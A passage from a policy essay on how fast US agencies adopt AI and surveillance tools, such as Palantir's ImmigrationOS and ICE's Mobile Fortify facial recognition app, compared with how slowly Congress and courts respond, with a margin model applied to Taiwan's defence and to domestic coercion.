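People can also know about a contract without knowing what the software does. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ICE and Palantir would not disclose how many people ImmigrationOS tracks, which agencies supply its data, or whether it has safeguards against mistaken identity. Palantir said it does not track US citizens related to undocumented immigrants. DHS says its enforcement campaign is lawful, although federal judges have repeatedly ruled against parts of it.

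During Trump's first term, Palantir said it would not work directly with ICE's deportation branch because of the risk of human rights violations. In 2025 it told its staff that the national conversation about immigration had shifted, and it took the work. Some employees resigned. A company's refusal lengthens L only as long as the company's leaders keep to it.

Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, is a clearer case of AI, and it spread faster than lawmakers responded. DHS's inventory shows that agents began using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop. Outsiders learned of it through 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which drew on leaked emails. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates that first report to 26 June, only a month or two after agents began using the app. DHS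 did not list the app in its public inventory until January 2026.

In September 2025, senators asked ICE about its use of facial recognition on American streets. Senator Markey's office later published a second letter, in which senators named the app, demanded that ICE stop using it and repeated the questions. In a House committee letter, lawmakers asked what authority allowed DHS to use a border tool inside the country. They objected that agents were using the app while developers were still testing it, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers demand answers on ICE facial recognition app as oversight fight intensifies*.

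Meanwhile, ICE was preparing to share the technology with local police who work with the agency. A privacy document listed 24 September 2025 as the launch date for their version, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. ICE's privacy office approved the document one day after that date.

Illinois sued in January 2026. The state objects that DHS keeps the data it collects through the app, including data about US citizens, for 15 years. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* reports that a 2023 directive had set department-wide requirements for facial recognition and that DHS has since rolled back its internal safeguards.

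*US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, members of Congress revived a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit authorization from Congress before using biometric systems. Fifteen months after the first report on the app, Congress's response was still only a bill. An R of 30 months may therefore be optimistic for surveillance that has no expiry date.

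### Threats from abroad and at home

So far, the margin has measured a government's power over people who can vote, sue or complain to their representatives. A country threatened by a foreign government mostly has to build defenses or find allies instead. For Taiwan, L is the time China takes to field a new capability, V is the time until Taiwan or the United States learns of it, and R is the time they need to field a defense. American acquisition is part of R here, but it determines L in the domestic case. A reform that speeds up American acquisition can therefore increase Taiwan's margin and reduce the domestic one.

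Suppose China takes 24 months to field a new kind of attack drone. The United States learns of it after six months and needs 36 more to field a defense. The margin is 24 − (6 + 36), or −18 months, so Taiwan would face the drones without protection for 18 months. If acquisition reform saved 15 months, that period would shrink to three. At home, the same saving would cut the imaginary drone's margin from 16 months to one.

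The two changes are equal in months but may differ in importance. Weighing them requires judging how likely each kind of coercion is and how much harm it would do. DoD can avoid some of the trade-off by speeding up the fielding of weapons such as anti-ship missiles, which would be of little use for coercion at home.

Surveillance software is harder to separate. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data and the Coast Guard has bought a tool for analyzing social media. Much of this data may be about Americans, even when the agency using it is interested in foreigners.

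The United States can also be the country making threats, in which case faster fielding leaves Congress less time to object and the threatened country less time to prepare. People there usually have little hope of stopping the threat in an American court, so much of their protection depends on what Congress learns and when.

### What each view predicts

People who consider slow adoption the main danger expect China to get comparable systems to its forces sooner than the United States does, and expect faster American buying to make an attack look less promising. Some think the damage has already happened. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, has said that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy, though his company sells AI to the military. The case for faster adoption would be weaker if Chinese AI projects took as long as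 American ones to reach ordinary units, or if Pacific units with the new drones were no better at stopping a landing in exercises than units without them. Continued Chinese pressure on Taiwan would be weaker evidence against it, since the pressure might have been worse without the drones.

Scholars who expect slow diffusion predict that L will remain long even once purchasing becomes quick, because units still have to retrain and reorganize. They would have to reconsider if ordinary headquarters, not just units picked for trials, rebuilt their work around a new AI tool within a year or two of receiving it. Mobile Fortify is some evidence against them, since agents across the country were using it within nine months of its introduction. But those agents already stopped people and checked their identities, so the app required little change in how they worked. Under Horowitz's theory, such a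 tool should be adopted quickly, so the case weakens the broad claim that AI spreads slowly more than it weakens his theory.

The record on autonomous weapons is not encouraging for those who value delay as a protection and expect legislators and judges to use the extra time. Congress could have put limits into law at any time since DoD publicly rewrote its directive in January 2023. Those three years of notice may have done less to prompt Congress than a few weeks of open conflict, since Forethought credits the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and DoD with putting autonomous weapons and surveillance on the congressional agenda.

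A better test of whether delay protects people would compare many systems. If it does, we would expect Congress to set limits before deployment more often for slow projects, such as the Navy's Orca submarine, than for software that arrives within months. If Congress acts only after a scandal in both cases, the extra years have done very little to protect the public.
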